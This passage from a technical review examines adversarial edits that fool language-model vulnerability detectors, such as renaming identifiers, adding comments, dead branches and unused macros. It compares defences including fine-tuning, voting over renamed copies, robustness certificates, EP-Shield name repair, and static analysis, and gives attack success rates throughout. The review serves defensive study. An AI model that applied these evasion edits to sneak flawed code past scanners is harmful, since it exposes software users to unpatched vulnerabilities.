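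When the models could abstain, a different graph network reached 99.9% accuracy and almost 100% robustness, but it answered only 29.3% of the cases. Abstention counts as robust. For 10% of the cases that the network had answered correctly, at least one edit made it abstain, so it gave the right answer under every edit in only 26.4% of all cases (0.293 × 0.90).

The value of abstaining in a vulnerability scanner depends on what happens to the code it abstains on. If that code is allowed through, an attacker only has to make the scanner abstain. If a person reviews it, the attack fails, but someone may have to read most of the code. Pruning may also be harder for vulnerability detection than for type prediction, because whether `strcpy` overflows a buffer can depend on the buffer's declaration, every check before the call and code in other functions.

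### Fine-tuning a large language model

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on vulnerable functions, both in their original form and with all five kinds of attack, plus 500 safe functions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then optimised new attack strings against the fine-tuned model, which is a much better test than reusing the old ones.

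| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| Success of comments | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Success of disabled blocks | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Success of unused macros | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Success of dead branches | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
| Recall on clean input | 31.04% | 24.72% |

The training almost eliminated two of the attacks but doubled the success rate of renaming, a rise of 46 percentage points. Chance in the search is unlikely to explain this rise, because the standard deviation across repeated searches on the original model was 11.3 points. Risse and Böhme had found that training on one edit gives little protection against others. Here the training included renaming, but a new search still found a name that worked.

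The training raised complete resistance about thirtyfold, but from only 0.13%. The share of all vulnerable functions that the model detected under every attack rose from about 0.04% (31.04% × 0.13%) to about 0.96%. In exchange, the model missed an additional 6.3% of vulnerable functions when there was no attack.

Sun and colleagues suggest that recall fell because the model had become too inclined to label unusual code as vulnerable. That would normally raise recall, so it doesn't explain the loss. They don't report a false-positive rate for the fine-tuned model. The comparison is also slightly uncertain because the scores before training match those for all 5,000 functions, while the scores after training come from a smaller test set.

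### Voting over renamed copies

Randomised smoothing changes the input at random several times and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Random changes could break the attack because a name optimised by the attacker may work only in its exact form. However, voting over edited copies does not always help, and Hort and colleagues found that it lowered a detector's accuracy.

Sun and colleagues made five copies of each function and randomly renamed up to two identifiers in each copy. This defence lowered the success rate of attacks that use optimised names by 8.9 percentage points against Llama 3.1 8B, 2.7 against CodeAstra and 1.6 against StarCoder2-15B. The attacks still succeeded 82.7% of the time against CodeAstra.

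Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, obtained much larger reductions with a method called ENBECOME, which makes 100 copies of the code and changes 90% of the identifiers in each by inserting, replacing or deleting characters. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against CodeBERT on defect detection.

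| Attack | No defence | Vote over 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12% | 8.80% |
| ALERT | 46.80% | 8.74% |
| CODA | 44.39% | 11.70% |
| Average | 42.43% | 9.74% |

The share of identifiers changed may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Suppose a function has six identifiers, one of which carries the attack, and the model gets the right answer on a copy only when that identifier has been changed. If each of five copies changes two identifiers at random, the one carrying the attack changes in a third of the copies on average, and the majority vote is right only 21% of the time. If each copy changes five identifiers, the vote is right 96% of the time. The studies also used different models and attacks, so this explanation is only partial.

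Han and colleagues report a 0.29% drop in accuracy in their abstract, but their results show a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%. Either way, scrambling most of the names barely affected accuracy. This suggests that names add little to the vote's accuracy, and that replacing them all with placeholders might stop renaming attacks completely with a single run of the model. Han and colleagues did not compare the two defences.

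The vote takes 0.72 seconds per function, compared with 0.010 and 0.015 seconds for two defences that retrain the model. Han and colleagues count the time spent creating the copies separately, as preparation, but every new function needs its own copies. Creating them took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 functions, which brings the total time to about two seconds per function. However, the method avoids retraining, which took 39 hours for one of the other two defences.

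Han and colleagues do not describe rerunning the attacks with the vote in place. An attacker who could query the defended system might find names that still work after a few characters change. The attacker might also rely on dead code, which renaming does not remove. CODA's low success rate doesn't show that voting stops structural attacks, because CODA also depends on new names.

### What a certificate guarantees

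Smoothing can also provide a certificate, a proof that renaming up to r identifiers won't change the vote. The proof by Han and colleagues assumes that each copy hides most identifiers and leaves k of the h identifiers readable. A copy of the attacked program can differ from the matching copy of the original only if at least one readable identifier is among the r that the attacker renamed. The chance of this is

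β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

In the worst case, every copy affected in this way switches to the wrong answer. The certificate therefore requires

p_low − β × p_high > 0.5

where p_low and p_high are bounds on the share of all possible copies that give the right answer. The method estimates these bounds from the votes.

Suppose `greet` were a longer function with six identifiers, each copy left one readable, and the model labelled at least 90% of the copies "vulnerable". With k = 1, β is r / 6, and p_high is at most 1. The certificate covers two renamed identifiers, because 0.90 − 2/6 = 0.57, but not three, because 0.90 − 3/6 = 0.40.

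In defect detection, certificates covered an average of 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers. Because this is an average, any particular function may have less protection, or none. An attacker can also rename every variable in a function, which far exceeds a limit of one or two renamed identifiers.

Another problem with these figures is that the proof assumes hidden names disappear completely, so that two copies are identical if the attacker changed only hidden names. ENBECOME instead changes a few characters in each hidden name, so a copy of the original might contain `buff` where a copy of the attacked version contains `quebue`, and the model could respond to them differently. The proof therefore doesn't cover the method as Han and colleagues describe it, although it would apply to a version that masked the names.

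A valid certificate covers only the stated kind of edit, so a certificate for renaming gives no protection against an added comment or a dead branch. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, because a vote that wrongly labels a function safe can be as stable as a correct one. Han and colleagues issue certificates only where the vote matches the known label, but someone scanning new code has no known label to check the vote against.

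### Finding and repairing suspicious names

A defender can look for names that seem out of place instead of changing names at random. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains EP-Shield, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to do this. EP-Shield rates how natural a function's names are on a scale from 1 to 5 and replaces suspicious ones with names that suit their purpose. The detector then reads the repaired code. GPT-4 produced the ratings and repairs that EP-Shield learned from.

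GPT-4 gave successful ALERT attacks an average rating of 1.94, which is surprisingly low given that participants in the study by Yang and colleagues gave ALERT's names an average of 3.95. This may be partly because GPT-4's instructions presented the code as an attack and showed the original beside it. A real defender receives only one version and doesn't know whether anyone has edited it.

The threshold determines how much clean code the defence flags. In the vulnerability-detection data, EP-Shield rated 3.9% of clean functions 2 or lower, 7.3% 3 or lower, and 62.3% 4 or lower. With a threshold of 2, a project that checks 1,000 clean functions would get about 39 false alarms. A false alarm does less harm here than in a vulnerability scanner because EP-Shield only renames variables, but the new names could still change a correct answer.

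Mu and colleagues tested the repairs on attacks that had fooled one of three models. The table shows the share of these attacks for which the repairs restored the model's correct answer.

| Model | Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | vulnerability detection | 92.2% | 95.9% |
| CodeGPT | vulnerability detection | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| PLBART | vulnerability detection | 87.5% | 87.2% |
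| CodeBERT | clone detection | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| CodeGPT | clone detection | 20.8% | 98.2% |
| PLBART | clone detection | 89.8% | 98.6% |

EP-Shield was more consistent than adversarial fine-tuning, which almost completely failed for CodeGPT on clone detection. EP-Shield also restored 87% to 99.5% of the answers changed by RNNS, a renaming attack it was not trained on. But in authorship attribution it restored only 69% to 77%, perhaps because new names also remove traces of the author's style.

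The vulnerability tests used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of Java test cases on which CodeBERT was already 98.9% accurate. Detectors are much less certain on real C functions, so repairs may be less reliable there. In the published training formula, EP-Shield receives both the unedited function and the attacked one. If it also received both in the repair tests, the results would overstate what a defender could achieve with the attacked version alone.

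Mu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about EP-Shield. Such an attacker could rate every candidate name with a similar model and discard those that score too low. Mu and colleagues suggest using the rating as a constraint on future attacks. Some existing attacks would already get through. In code summarisation, 43% of the successful BeamAttack examples against CodeBERT had a rating of 3 or higher. EP-Shield deals only with names, so attacks that use comments or dead branches would need a separate defence.

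### Evidence from outside the model

A static analyser looks for flaws with explicit rules instead of learned features. For `greet`, it could track the data from `name` to `buf`, determine that the buffer holds 16 bytes and report that nothing limits the copy. Renaming the buffer or adding a comment wouldn't affect this analysis. But an analyser can also miss flaws. A rule that only searches for `strcpy` would miss a hand-written copying loop, and an analysis limited to one function can't account for that function's callers.

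Sun and colleagues exclude systems that combine a language model with static or dynamic analysis, so their success rates don't apply to such systems. How much a combination helps depends on how it makes its decision. Suppose an attack lowers a detector's recall from 70% to 30%, while an analyser finds 50% of the flaws with or without the attack. The detector wrongly flags 10% of safe functions and the analyser 20%. If their errors are independent, a system that flags a function when either tool does has a recall of 85% without the attack and 65% with it, but wrongly flags 28% of safe functions. Requiring both tools to flag the function reduces false alarms to 2%, but recall is then 35% without the attack and 15% with it.

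| The project blocks code if | Recall without the attack | Recall under attack | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the detector flags it | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| either one flags it | 85% | 65% | 28% |
| both flag it | 35% | 15% | 2% |

Blocking code when either the detector or a second method flags it limits the damage from the attack but produces more false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but lets the attacker succeed by fooling the detector alone. The two methods' errors are unlikely to be independent, since a flaw that is hard for one to find may also be hard for the other.

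The most direct way to deal with false alarms is to run the program. A tester, or an agent such as AgentXploit in its second stage, looks for an input that triggers the reported flaw. For `greet`, this input is the long name suggested earlier. If that name makes `greet` write outside the buffer, the overflow is real, whatever the variables are called. But the input has to come through a route an attacker can use, so calling `greet` directly, which skips its callers' checks, proves little.

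Confirmation can't recover a flaw that the detector never reported, because it starts from the detector's list. In the earlier worked example, two edits reduced the number of vulnerable functions detected from 700 to 300 out of 1,000. Suppose the detector also flags 1,000 safe functions, and the tester finds a working input for 80% of the real flaws on the list. Confirmation removes all 1,000 false alarms and leaves 240 confirmed flaws. Every report is now correct, but recall has fallen from 30% to 24%, and the 400 flaws that the edits hid are still hidden. In general,

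confirmed recall = share of flaws reported × share of reported flaws confirmed

so confirmation can never raise recall above the detector's own.

A failed search for an exploit is also only weak evidence that code is safe. The agent that Zhang and Chen used to check labels left about a third of the DiverseVul cases undecided. If a project treats every unconfirmed report as a false alarm, it will dismiss some real flaws.

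A project can find more of the hidden flaws by lowering the detector's threshold and using confirmation to remove the extra false alarms. This takes more computing time, and if an attack pushes scores close to zero, the project may have to test almost everything. The project can also use a method that doesn't depend on the detector's reports, such as static analysis or fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for errors. Fuzzing can find a flaw in code that the model classified as safe, but only if the project can build and run the code and the generated inputs reach the faulty line.
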